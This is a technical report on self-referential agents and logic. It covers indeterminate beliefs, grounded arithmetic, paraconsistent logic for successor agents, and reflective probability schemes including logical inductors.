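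Caie then appeals to the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the description of an agent's mind on which the agent is most rational. Someone committed to classical logic has a good reason to reject a description with indeterminate beliefs, but someone who has already given up classical logic because of the liar sentence has no such reason and should accept it. Caie doesn't try to decide whether the liar sentence should make us give up classical logic.

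Caie also argues that the usual views about the liar sentence, which tell an agent to take some definite attitude towards it, bring back the paradoxes of belief. Caie proposes instead that "the agent believes the liar sentence" should have the same status as the liar sentence. This is close to treating infallibility as an ideal of rationality, since belief would match truth even where truth is indeterminate.

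Whether beliefs can be indeterminate depends on what beliefs are. On an "atomistic" view, each belief is a separate state in the head with its own content, and Caie grants that this may not allow for indeterminacy. On a "holistic" view, an agent has one overall state that divides the possible worlds into those it rules out and those it doesn't, and we ascribe particular beliefs on that basis. This view naturally allows for indeterminate beliefs. The agents in the earlier sections resemble those on the atomistic view, since a program that keeps a list of its predictions either has "A=1" on the list or doesn't.

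### Grounded arithmetic

The computer scientist Bryan Ford interprets the gap differently. In a talk, *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic* (2026), Ford proposed that Kripke's grounded sentences are computations that end with 1 or 0, and ungrounded sentences are computations that never end. A paracomplete logic allows sentences that are neither true nor false.

*Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction* (Ford, 2024) introduced the idea. *Have a thing?* (Bobrow, Ford and Milenković, 2025) develops it into grounded arithmetic, a system in which any definition may refer to itself, even L ≡ ¬L. To keep the system consistent, the paper adds a precondition to some rules of inference. One must prove "φ or not φ" before refuting φ by deriving a contradiction from it, or before concluding φ → ψ by assuming φ and deriving ψ.

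This blocks the argument about the contrary agent at its first step. To conclude from the contradiction that the agent doesn't predict 1, one would first have to prove that it either does or doesn't, and the only apparent way to prove that is to complete the same argument. Curry's paradox fails for the same reason. Classical rules still apply to sentences that have a value, and "not not φ" always implies φ, unlike in intuitionistic logic.

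In *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL*, Srikanth and Ford (2026) prove that the liar is a computation that never ends, and they check each step with a proof assistant. Suppose the liar produced a value after some number of steps. The liar is defined as its own negation, so the sentence inside the negation would have to produce a value in fewer steps. But that sentence is the liar again, so the number of steps would have to decrease forever, which is impossible. They prove the same for the truth-teller, whose program only calls itself.

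Bobrow and colleagues also prove that a minimal version of the system is consistent, can express any computation, and proves every closed statement that is true in the sense that its computation ends with "true". This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorems, which assume classical logic. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines, within a stronger version of the system, a truth predicate for that version's whole language, which Tarski's theorem forbids in classical logic. An agent reasoning in this version could use the predicate as a P that is right about every grounded sentence.

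The restrictions also affect ordinary reasoning. To prove "if I do 1, I get 10" by assuming A=1, an agent would first have to prove that A=1 has a value. That should be easy for a program that certainly halts because its search is limited, but not for one that might search forever. Proving that a general statement has a value is harder still. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) proves that for some properties the system proves every instance, F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, while "every number has F" has no value.

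### Is there a working agent like this?

None of these theories describes an infallible predictor of a contrary agent that acts. An agent that finishes deliberating outputs 1 or 2, so "A=1" is either true or false. Infallibility requires P(A=1) to have the same truth value as "A=1", and contrariness requires it to have the opposite one. This argument uses only the values 1 and 0, which work the same way in Kripke's theory, Łukasiewicz logic and classical logic. The theories have models only because these leave open what the agent does.

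The theories support this objection. If the agent is a program that halts, "A=1" is a sentence of arithmetic. Kripke's construction gives all such sentences ordinary values from the start, and Restall's collapse result shows that Łukasiewicz's logic does too. We reached the value ½ only by treating "A=1" as short for a sentence about P, rather than as a report of a program's output. Supervaluation makes "A=1 or A=2" true without making either half true, but a program that outputs 1 or 2 makes one half true.

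In grounded arithmetic, the gap corresponds to a computation that never finishes. If the predictor works by running the agent, and the agent waits for the prediction before it acts, neither ever produces an output. A programmer could force an output by giving the predictor a time limit and a default answer. If the default is "no", the agent does 1, and if it is "yes", the agent does 2.

These two repairs correspond to two classical theories of truth that Caie constructs from Kripke's by rounding ½ down or up. Both theories describe working agents, but each keeps only half of the infallibility axiom. Rounding P(A=1) down to 0 makes everything the agent predicts true, but the agent will do 1 without predicting it. Rounding P(A=1) up to 1 makes the agent predict every truth, but it also falsely predicts that it will do 1.

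A defender of gaps can reply that a theory can be useful to an agent even if it doesn't describe a working contrary agent. Agents read programs that other people wrote, and some of those programs may be contrary or may never halt. If a classical theory contains an infallible P, a single contrary program makes the theory prove every sentence. In grounded arithmetic, the agent can't prove anything about that program's output, which is correct if the program never produces any, and it can still reason about everything else.

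This is a good reason to allow gaps when reasoning about programs that may run forever, but it doesn't make it possible to predict a working contrary agent infallibly. Caie also replies that indeterminate beliefs can still help explain action. Perhaps it is indeterminate whether an agent believes it will do 1, although it definitely does 2. But a program has to read something definite, such as a stored bit, to act. If the bit is definite and the belief is not, the program is contrary to the bit rather than the belief, so the contrariness axiom no longer holds for P.

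Degrees of truth fit a working agent if its action also comes in degrees. Suppose an agent opens a valve by the fraction 1 − v whenever it predicts that it will open the valve by v. It can correctly predict that it will open the valve halfway. But "the valve is half open" is then an ordinary true sentence, so classical logic can describe this agent just as well.

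## Can an agent reason with a contradiction about itself?

The theories in the previous section avoid contradictions by denying some sentences an ordinary truth value. One can also accept the contradictions and limit what follows from them. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. A paraconsistent logic lacks this property, so an agent that reasons in one could prove both "A=1" and "not A=1" without also proving every other sentence.

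Physicists have reasoned from contradictory assumptions before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), Bohr's theory of the atom held that an orbiting electron radiates no energy, but it also used Maxwell's equations, which imply that it does. Physicists didn't infer everything else from this contradiction, and they didn't have to believe it was true. The belief that some contradictions are true is a further view, called dialetheism, which Graham Priest holds about sentences like the liar.

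### The Logic of Paradox

Priest's *The logic of paradox* (1979) introduced the Logic of Paradox, or LP, in which a sentence can be true (t), false (f) or both (b). As before, φ → ψ is short for "not φ, or ψ".

| φ | ψ | not φ | φ and ψ | φ or ψ | φ → ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
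| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

These are Kleene's tables with b in place of ½. Unlike Kleene's logic, LP accepts a sentence with the value b. An argument is valid in LP if its conclusion has the value t or b whenever each of its premises does.

In the sixth row, let φ be the liar sentence and ψ be "the moon is cheese". Since φ has the value b, so do "not φ" and "not φ, or ψ" (that is, φ → ψ). An agent therefore accepts φ and φ → ψ, although ψ is false. So LP doesn't allow detachment (modus ponens), the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. Without this step, the usual argument from a contradiction to every sentence also fails.

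LP has exactly the same theorems as classical logic and loses only some inferences from premises. Any premises that lead to a contradiction in classical logic also lead to one in LP, so switching to LP doesn't make an inconsistent theory consistent.

LP allows an infallible predictor of the contrary agent, which does 1 exactly when it doesn't predict 1. If P(A=1) has the value b, then P(A=1) ↔ A=1 and A=1 ↔ ¬P(A=1) both have the value b, whatever the value of "A=1". The agent can therefore do 2, and only the prediction is contradictory. This is better than a truth-value gap, under which neither axiom was true. But the objection about stored bits still applies, since no bit is both 1 and 0.

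### What the trust axiom proves in LP

Priest (2017) shows in *What If?* that the trust axiom still leads to a contradiction in LP, by an argument much like the Knower paradox. Suppose the language has a term for the substitution used in the diagonal lemma, so that some sentence λ is identical to ¬□λ, not just equivalent to it. The trust axiom for λ is "¬□λ or λ". Both halves are the same sentence, so T proves λ. By necessitation, T also proves □λ, which contradicts λ.

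This contradiction extends to a finite calculation. T's proof of λ has some code number n, and T proves that n codes a proof of λ. But λ implies that no number does, so T also proves that n doesn't. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" was wrong only about searches that never end, but a machine could finish checking whether n codes a proof of λ.

An arithmetic can contain such contradictions without being trivial. One example merges all the ordinary numbers from a trillion upward into a single object. An equation is true of the merged object if it holds for some of the numbers in it, and false if it fails for some. "A trillion equals a trillion and one" is then both true and false, but 0=1 is still only false, and every truth about the ordinary numbers still holds in LP. *Paraconsistent Logic for Dialethic Arithmetics* (Tedder, 2014) studies models of this kind and gives axioms for inconsistent arithmetics.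 These models are less reassuring for an agent that reasons about proofs, because the code numbers of proofs tend to be large enough to be merged.

### Doing without detachment

Priest compares two ways of stating the truth schema, "φ is true if and only if φ", for a language that contains its own truth predicate. One uses the material conditional of LP. The other adds a stronger conditional that allows detachment but not contraction.

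With the material conditional, a simple model shows that the schema isn't trivial. The model keeps the ordinary numbers, so arithmetic doesn't change, and "is true" both applies and doesn't apply to every sentence. Every instance of the schema then has the value b (both true and false) on one side, which is enough for LP to accept it. Priest considers this model completely implausible as an account of truth, but other models confine the contradictions to ungrounded sentences. The material conditional also gives the liar and Curry's paradox the same solution.

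The main disadvantage of the material conditional is that someone who accepts "everything the oracle says is true", and hears the oracle say φ, can't conclude φ. It is also a poor version of the ordinary "if". For example, suppose you deny that if there is a good god, the prayers of evil people will be answered. In LP, as in classical logic, it follows that there is a good god. Priest finds no decisive reason to prefer either conditional for the paradoxes of truth, though he prefers the material one for set theory.

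An agent can recover much of detachment by using it as a default, as adaptive logics do. It concludes q from p and "not p, or q", and withdraws q if it later learns "not p" as well. An unrelated contradiction does not affect this conclusion. Priest describes a logic that works this way by considering only models that contain no more contradictions than the premises require.

Beall (2013), in *Free of Detachment*, explains the default differently. In LP, φ and φ → ψ do imply "either ψ, or both φ and not φ". When people infer ψ, they choose the first option because they reject contradictions. Beall regards rejecting contradictions as a principle of rational belief, not of logic, and it has exceptions, since a dialetheist accepts the contradiction in the liar paradox. On this view, someone who programs an agent to reason in LP also has to program the principle and its exceptions.

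### Successors that use LP

*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, posted by IAFF User 4 in 2015, proposes LP as a way around the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a parent agent from trusting a successor that reasons in the same theory. The draft's arithmetic, PA⋆, proves its own truth schema without proving every sentence. A parent could therefore accept whatever its successor proves, and every generation could use the same theory.

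With the material conditional, however, the parent can't complete its argument. It knows that the successor will perform b only if □(b → G), and it has the trust axiom □(b → G) → (b → G). Without detachment, it can't conclude b → G from these. It can conclude only that either b → G holds or it is both true and false that a proof of b → G exists. Priest makes the same point about proofs in general, that one can infer φ only by default from "T proves φ" and the soundness of T.

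A stronger conditional would solve this, and a reader asked whether LP⊃, an extension of LP with such a conditional, would work. IAFF User 4 replied that a conditional with contraction would make the schema trivial, but guessed that the schema holds for the conditional of RM3, another three-valued logic, and so probably for that of LP⊃. This guess is wrong because, in both logics, a conditional is f if its first part is t or b and its second part is f, and it is t if its first part is f. Let k be "if k is true, then ⊥". If "k is true" is t or b, then k is f, and if "k is true" is f, then k is t. The schema therefore fails for k in every case.

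Another reader asked when a proof that an action achieves the goal guarantees that it does. It doesn't always, since in the procrastination paradox every agent has a proof that a button will be pressed and none presses it. The reader wondered whether the guarantee might hold for some class of sentences, but doubted that it holds for sentences saying that every number passes a certain check. IAFF User 4's replies don't address the question. If PA⋆ proves the trust axiom for its own proofs, the doubt is justified, because PA⋆ then proves λ, a false sentence of this kind. λ says that no number codes a proof of λ, but such a number exists.

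### Proving both success and failure

The draft's agent performs an action a if it proves a → G. It might also prove a → ¬G. The draft suggests that the agent could do something else once it realises there is a contradiction, but the reader objected that no part of the formal agent realises anything. It looks for one kind of proof and acts when it finds one. The reader then suggested a stricter condition:

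(a → G) and ¬(a → ¬G)

This condition was meant to express that a *consistently* achieves G, though the reader suspected that "consistently" is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. IAFF User 4 thought the condition might work, since it requires only that a → G be true and not also false. IAFF User 4 later said that every paraconsistent agent should have it, because otherwise agents would do things they can prove will fail. IAFF User 4 had found no case in which the condition goes wrong, but had not proved that none exists.

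Such a case exists when a is true and G is both true and false. Then a → G, a → ¬G and the whole condition all have the value b, so LP accepts the condition. With the material conditional, ¬(a → ¬G) is also equivalent to "a and G", for the same reason that denying the conditional about prayers implied the existence of a good god. So although the condition was meant to detect contradictions, an agent that uses it does a only if it first proves that it will do a, which makes it an obedient agent.

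One can express "consistently" by adding an operator to LP. Priest discusses one that makes "φ is consistent" plainly false if φ has the value b, and plainly true otherwise. An agent could then require that a → G be both true and consistent. But this operator also lets one define a negation that behaves classically, and with that negation a new liar sentence. The material truth schema would not make the resulting theory trivial, but the rules for inferring "φ is true" from φ and φ from "φ is true" would. The agent would therefore have to restrict these rules, which it needs to act on a successor's report that something is true.

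### Which step of Löb's proof fails?

A theory that proves every instance of trust without being trivial must be an exception to Löb's theorem. When a reader asked which step of the theorem's proof fails in PA⋆, IAFF User 4 said they had found no discussion of this in the literature and offered two conjectures. The formula [φ and (φ → ψ)] → ψ might not be a theorem, or, more likely in their view, the self-referential sentence used in the proof might not exist in a modal version of LP.

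If → is the material conditional, neither conjecture explains why Löb's proof fails in LP. The formula in the first conjecture is a classical tautology, so it is also a theorem of LP. The self-referential sentence in the second is available in any theory with enough arithmetic, by the diagonal lemma. The proof fails because one of its premises, distribution, depends on detachment, which is invalid in LP.

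The last line of the proof also fails. If φ is 0=1, □ψ and □ψ → φ from the earlier lines can both have the value b while φ is plainly false, as in the example with the moon.

IAFF User 4 called the part of the draft about contradictory verdicts "fairly unpolished" and said their own understanding of paraconsistency was very incomplete. The proposal shows that trust needn't make a theory trivial, but it doesn't yet describe an agent that can use this trust.

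### Self-interest and contradictory knowledge

Daynes, Pagas and colleagues (2015), in *Paraconsistent games and the limits of rational self-interest*, use LP to study players who reason about each other. In their Soros Game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gives a banker one of two instructions: "Give the other player $5" or "Give me $1". If both take the dollar, each ends up with $1, and if both give, each gets $5. If only one gives, the taker gets $6 and the giver nothing. They play once, without communicating, and both know all the axioms that describe the game. Two of these axioms express self-interest:

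- **Dominance:** a player who knows that an option pays more, whatever the other player does, chooses it.
- **Comparison:** a player who knows "if I choose x, I get y" and "if I choose z, I get w", where y is more than w, chooses x.

Both players take the dollar because taking dominates giving. Both can work this out, so each knows that they choose alike, and therefore that "if I give, I get $5" and "if I take, I get $1". Each compares these payoffs and gives. Each player then both takes and gives, which the axioms rule out.

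The comparison axiom is enough to explain the contradiction, which Daynes and colleagues attribute to conflict between players whose choices depend on each other. The axiom has the same flaw as this report's opening axiom, which required an agent to maximise its payoff. Once a player knows that she will take the dollar, she also knows that "if I give, I get $6" is true, because its first part is false. The comparison axiom then requires her to give. This argument doesn't depend on how the other player reasons.

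Daynes and colleagues grant that the material conditional isn't the ordinary "if", but they still defend the axiom. They argue that a player who violated it would have to think, "I know that I'll choose x and get less, or choose z and get more, and yet I'll choose x," which no rational player would think. But if a player knows that she will take the dollar and get $1, the "or" statement follows from its first half, whatever the second half is, so she can think this without being irrational.

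They then replace classical logic with LP and a knowledge operator. The axioms are still inconsistent, but Daynes and colleagues prove that every contradiction they imply involves knowledge. It follows that some things are both known and not known, but not, for example, that a player both has and doesn't have $5 in her hand. They conclude that the contradictions about knowledge leave self-interested decision-making "stymied".

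The proof uses a model with two worlds, in which players know whatever holds in both. In one world, both players simply take the dollar. In the other, it is both true and false that they take it, and both true and false that they give. The axioms remain acceptable if we change the model so that both players simply give in the first world and receive $5 in both worlds. So in LP the payoffs stay consistent, but the axioms, including those of self-interest, don't imply that anyone takes the dollar or that anyone gives.

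Daynes and colleagues recommend replacing self-interest with a moral rule, under which each player maximises the other's payoff. Both players then give, without contradiction. But this seems to depend on how one writes the rule. A rule written in the form of the comparison axiom would fail in the same way, because a player who knows that she will give also knows "if I take, the other player gets $6".

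The paper reports that Priest takes the contradiction as proof that no agent can satisfy these axioms. That is the better conclusion here, since the axioms don't describe any program. With a better conditional, Priest expects a dilemma instead, in which a player rationally ought to do something and also ought not to do it. The dilemma isn't a contradiction, but it doesn't settle what the player should do.

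### From contradictory conclusions to one action

An agent that accepts contradictions still has to output either 1 or 2. If it can prove both that an action will succeed and that it will fail, it needs a further rule for choosing what to do. The simplest rule is to act on the first proof it finds, but then the search order determines the action, as it did for the obedient programs, and the payoffs may not matter.

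A more careful program would do a if it finds a proof of a → G and, within some limit, no proof of a → ¬G. This rule is well defined because a limited search either finds a proof or doesn't. But to approve a successor that uses this rule, a parent has to predict whether the successor will find a proof of a → ¬G. A theory like PA⋆ may well prove that no such proof exists even when one does, as it does with λ.

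Detachment by default has a different problem, which an example from the encyclopedia illustrates. Suppose an agent accepts these five sentences, where t now stands for "the successor is safe":

- p
- not p, or r
- not r, or s
- not s
- s, or t

The agent first concludes t from the last two sentences. It then derives r from the first two, and s from r and the third. But it also accepts "not s", so it can no longer rely on "not s", and it withdraws t. This correction is sensible for an agent that only reasons, but an agent that built the successor as soon as it concluded t can't undo that.

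## Can an agent have consistent probabilities about its own beliefs?

An agent can also keep classical logic, in which every sentence about the agent is true or false, and be unsure which. From here on, P(φ) is the probability from 0 to 1 that the agent assigns to φ, rather than a yes-or-no prediction. Such an agent might not want to be right about everything it does, but it would at least want to know its own probabilities.

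Even this is too much to ask if the knowledge has to be exact. Consider the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%". The diagonal lemma supplies a formal version:

g ↔ P(g) < 0.3

Suppose the agent is always certain what its probabilities are. If P(g) is below 0.3, the agent is certain that it is, and therefore certain of g, so P(g) is 1. If P(g) is 0.3 or more, the agent is certain of that, and therefore certain that g is false, so P(g) is 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(g) cannot have any value. Beyond this certainty, the argument assumes only that provably equivalent sentences have the same probability and that P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1.

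### Probabilities and degrees of truth

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz looked for the closest thing to exact self-knowledge that a probabilistic agent can have. They required P to be coherent, meaning that it comes from a weighting of the models of T. Every sentence is true or false in each model, and P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

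*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a reader's guide to their paper, lists three axioms that are supposed to be equivalent to this:

- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- Tautologies have probability 1.
- Contradictions have probability 0.

Readers of the guide noticed that nothing in the list seems to force "φ and ψ" to have the same probability as "ψ and φ". Adding the rule that equivalent sentences have equal probability fixes this and makes the third axiom redundant. The axioms lead back to models because we can use P to build a theory at random. We go through all sentences in order, and whenever the theory so far leaves a sentence φ undecided, we add φ with its probability under P, conditional on that theory, and otherwise add ¬φ. The result is a consistent theory that settles every sentence, and it contains φ with probability P(φ).

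A probability of ½ is therefore very different from the value ½ in Łukasiewicz logic, where the values of φ and ψ determine the value of "φ and ψ". Probability isn't truth-functional in this way. If two fair coins are tossed, "the first lands heads" and "the second lands heads" each have probability ½, and the probability of both is ¼. "The first lands heads" and "the first lands tails" also each have probability ½, but the probability of both is 0. "φ or not φ" always has probability 1. An agent can also give "A=1" a probability of ½ even though its program definitely outputs 2, so the objection that working programs have definite outputs doesn't apply to probabilities.

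The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) gives another reason to prefer probabilities to truth-value gaps. In a theory with gaps, many self-referential sentences have no truth value, including ordinary and useful ones, and no predicate in the language identifies the sentences that lack one.

### Almost exact self-knowledge

Christiano and colleagues' scheme applies to every sentence φ, including sentences about P, and to all rational numbers a and b:

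If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. This scheme still rules out most values of P(g). If P(g) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that P(g) is between 0.35 and 0.45, so it would be certain that g is false. If P(g) were 0.2, the agent would be certain that P(g) is between 0.1 and 0.3, so it would be certain that g is true.

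But P(g) can be exactly 0.3. For each open interval around 0.3, such as the one from 0.29 to 0.31, the agent is then certain that P(g) lies inside it. An open interval excludes its endpoints, so any that contains 0.3 also contains smaller numbers, and the agent can remain uncertain whether P(g) is below 0.3. It can give that claim, which is g itself, a probability of 0.3, which matches P(g) = 0.3. The sentence g is false, since 0.3 isn't below 0.3.

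Even with all these intervals, the agent is not certain that P(g) is exactly 0.3, because 30% of the weight is on models with extra "infinite" numbers, in which P(g) is below 0.3 by less than any ordinary fraction. So for each number n, the agent is certain that P(g) is within 1/n of 0.3, but it assigns a probability of at most 70% to the claim that this holds for every n.

To prove that some P satisfies the scheme, consider the set of all coherent probability assignments that give the theorems of T probability 1. For each assignment P in this set, list every true statement of the form "P(φ) is strictly between a and b". Let f(P) be the set of assignments that give every statement on P's list probability 1. We need a P that belongs to f(P), since it is then certain of everything on its own list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees one if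 four conditions hold:

1. The set of assignments is non-empty, convex and compact. Convex means that a weighted average of two members is also a member. Compactness follows from a theorem of Tychonoff's.
2. f(P) is never empty. Take a model of T and let the symbol P in it stand for the actual assignment P. Everything on the list is true in this model, so we can give it all the weight.
3. f(P) is convex, because averaging two assignments that are certain of a statement gives another that is certain of it.
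4. f has a closed graph. If P₁, P₂, … approach P, and Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ), then Q is in f(P).

The last condition needs open intervals. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so is Pₙ(φ) from some n onwards. From then on, Qₙ gives that statement probability 1, so Q does too. With closed intervals, the argument would fail because P(φ) could equal b while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly larger.

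### What the agent still cannot assert

P isn't a truth predicate, although MIRI called the result a loophole in Tarski's theorem that a language can't contain its own truth predicate. Let h be a sentence equivalent to P(h) < 1. If P(h) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that and therefore of h, which would make P(h) equal to 1. So P(h) is 1, and h is false. The agent is certain of a false sentence about itself, although its error about P(h) is smaller than any positive fraction.

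The agent also can't be certain of the scheme it satisfies. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, it can't give a positive probability to the claim R that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the scheme. If coherence includes certainty about the theorems of T, the sentence h is enough to show this. Suppose R and h are both true. By h, P(h) is below 1, and by the scheme, the agent is certain that P(h) is below 1. That statement is equivalent to h, so coherence makes P(h) equal to 1, a contradiction. R therefore implies that h is false. The agent gives h a probability of 1, so it must give R a probability of 0.

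The post came out of an attempt to have an agent learn to trust its own probabilities. The idea was to start with a small probability that R is true and condition on R repeatedly, which fails if the starting probability has to be 0. The aim was to reason about reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the devices. According to the post, another coherent assignment gives probability 1 to both its own coherence and the scheme, but doesn't satisfy the scheme.

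A reader suggested a looser version, in which the agent believes only that its beliefs about its probabilities are right to within a small ε, and hoped that this would also stop an agent from forever putting off pressing a button, as in the procrastination paradox. Each instance of such a version follows from the original scheme, but it remained unclear whether an agent can be certain of the general statement for all sentences at once. One participant thought Christiano had proved that it can't if ε is small enough, but didn't remember the details. A separate reply sketched a possible proof and cautioned that it might only rule out something slightly stronger.

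### Axioms for probabilities of probabilities

Christiano and colleagues construct a particular kind of P. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, instead ask what a theory of such probabilities should assume. "Typefree" means that P applies to sentences that themselves contain P. Their base system keeps classical logic and has these axioms and rules:

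- The usual axioms for the rational numbers, including PA for the natural numbers.
- P gives each sentence one value, from 0 to 1.
- A sentence that doesn't mention P has probability 1 exactly when it is true.
- P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ).
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) − P(φ and ψ), and this is at least as large as P(φ) and P(ψ).
- **Necessitation:** if the system proves φ, it also proves P(φ) = 1.

The system leaves out "if P(φ) = 1, then φ", because combining it with necessitation would bring back the Knower paradox. Cieśliński and colleagues see little reason to want it, since people reasonably become certain of things they observe and can still be wrong.

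The third axiom is strong enough to imply the infallibility axiom for an agent whose program only searches for proofs. For such an agent, "A=1" is a sentence of arithmetic, so the system proves that P(A=1) is 1 exactly when A=1. This causes no contradiction, because a contrary agent's program would have to mention P. But the third axiom also requires the agent to be certain of every truth of arithmetic, which no program can be.

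The system becomes inconsistent if we add positive introspection as an axiom, which says that if I am certain of φ, I am certain that I am certain of it. We can show this with a sentence λ equivalent to "I am not certain of λ".

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ ↔ P(λ) ≠ 1 | self-reference |
| 2 | P(P(λ)=1 → ¬λ) = 1 | necessitation, from 1 |
| 3 | P(P(λ)=1) = 1 → P(¬λ) = 1 | from 2 |
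| 4 | P(λ) = 1 → P(P(λ)=1) = 1 | the new axiom |
| 5 | P(λ) = 1 → P(¬λ) = 1 | from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | P(λ) ≠ 1 | from 5, since P(λ) and P(¬λ) add up to 1 |
| 7 | λ | from 1 and 6 |
| 8 | P(λ) = 1 | necessitation, from 7 |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Negative introspection, "if I am not certain of φ, I am certain that I am not", also makes the system inconsistent, and so does its converse. The published version, *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (2024), gives the full proof for the converse. Adding the converse of positive introspection, "if I am certain that I am certain of φ, then I am certain of φ", keeps the system consistent.

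Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't rule out an agent that happens to be introspective. Line 8 applies necessitation to line 7, which depends on the new axiom. This step would not be available if introspection were true of the agent but not an axiom.

The system also can't prove, for every φ, that if it proves φ then P(φ) = 1, although necessitation guarantees this for each theorem. If it could prove this when φ is 0=1, it would prove that it has no proof of 0=1, because it already proves that P(0=1) = 0. By Gödel's second theorem, it would then be inconsistent.

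σ-additivity, a standard axiom of probability theory, requires the probability that some number has property F to be the limit of the probabilities of "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)" as n grows. Adding it to the base system produces a system that is consistent but ω-inconsistent, which Cieśliński and colleagues consider almost as bad as a contradiction. Christiano's agent violates σ-additivity because it gives a probability of at least 30% to the claim that P(g) differs from 0.3 by 1/n or more for some n, but probability 0 to every finite disjunction of such cases.

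Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, extends Kripke's construction to probabilities and preserves introspection in a different way. A sentence's probability may be known only to lie in some range, and for some self-referential sentences that range is 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore states introspection using a truth predicate, roughly as "if it is true that P(φ) is at least a, I am certain that this is true". In this construction neither "P(g) is below 0.3" nor its negation is true, so the principle requires nothing of the agent in the problematic case. The construction has the same drawback as Kripke's theory of truth, since "g or not g" no longer has probability 1.

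### Should an agent prefer incoherent probabilities?

The proposals so far keep coherence wherever possible and weaken self-knowledge. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Caie argues that an agent may do better without coherence. Let π be the sentence "my probability for π is below ½". The inaccuracy of a probability is the square of its distance from the sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), and the agent's total inaccuracy is the sum of its inaccuracies for π and ¬π.

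| P(π) | P(¬π) | Is π true? | Total inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | yes | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | no | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The third row is the best that a coherent agent can do. The fourth row is better than every other pair, although its probabilities for π and ¬π add up to 1.5. The agent in the fourth row can also know its exact probability for π. It is certain of ¬π because it is certain that this probability isn't below ½.

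A bookmaker who knows the agent's probabilities can make any agent lose money on π, so the usual argument against incoherence has little force here. That argument is that a bookmaker can offer an incoherent agent a set of bets that it considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. With $1 stakes, the coherent agent in the third row pays 50 cents for a bet on π, which is false, and loses another 50 cents by selling a bet on ¬π for 50 cents and paying out $1. The agent in the fourth row loses 50 cents on π and nothing on ¬π.

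Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that Caie's standard would require much more than incoherence. Agents would sometimes have to be wrong about their own probabilities, or be less than certain of simple logical truths, and the verdict could depend on how one measures inaccuracy. For example, let χ be "my probability for 2+2=4 is above 0.99, and my probability for χ is below ½". If the agent gives 2+2=4 a probability above 0.99, then χ behaves like π and adds an inaccuracy of at least 0.25. If the agent lowers that probability to 0.99, χ is false and the agent can give it probability 0. The total inaccuracy is then 0.0001, so by Caie's standard the agent should be less than certain that 2+2=4.

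This seems a better reason to reject the standard than to reject coherence. An agent that follows the standard chooses its beliefs partly for their effect on which sentences are true, and its doubt about 2+2=4 has nothing to do with arithmetic.

### Probabilities as prices

No program can compute a coherent P that is certain of all theorems of PA. Coherence is also too strong a requirement for a reasoner with limited time. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1+1=2 implies that the digit is a 7, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1+1=2.

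Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, replace coherence with a condition that a program can meet. They treat each sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the agent publishes prices, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ. Meanwhile, a theorem prover for T slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders buy and sell at the agent's prices. A trader is a sequence of daily trading strategies that a program can write out in polynomial time. Each strategy must respond continuously to the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a sudden large change in the trade.

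A trader exploits the prices if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. "Possible" here means consistent, by propositional logic, with what the theorem prover has listed so far. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can do this for any T. The program imitates all the traders, each with a limited budget, and combines them into one. Every day it looks for prices at which the combined trader would gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Since the combined trader's trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

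Many consequences of this condition are proved by showing that a trader could otherwise make unlimited profits. Suppose an efficient program lists one theorem per day, and the theorems have extremely long proofs. If the agent kept pricing them well below $1, a trader could do this by buying each one and waiting for its proof. The agent must therefore eventually price the nth theorem near $1 by day n, perhaps long before anyone proves it. The price of any single sentence must also converge, since otherwise a trader could keep buying it at low prices and selling it at high ones.

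If T is consistent, a logical inductor also becomes nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, for any computable f, however fast it grows. But if T is sound, it can neither prove nor refute its own consistency. The inductor's probability that T is consistent then converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, as does its probability for any sentence that T can neither prove nor refute.

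### What a logical inductor knows about its own prices

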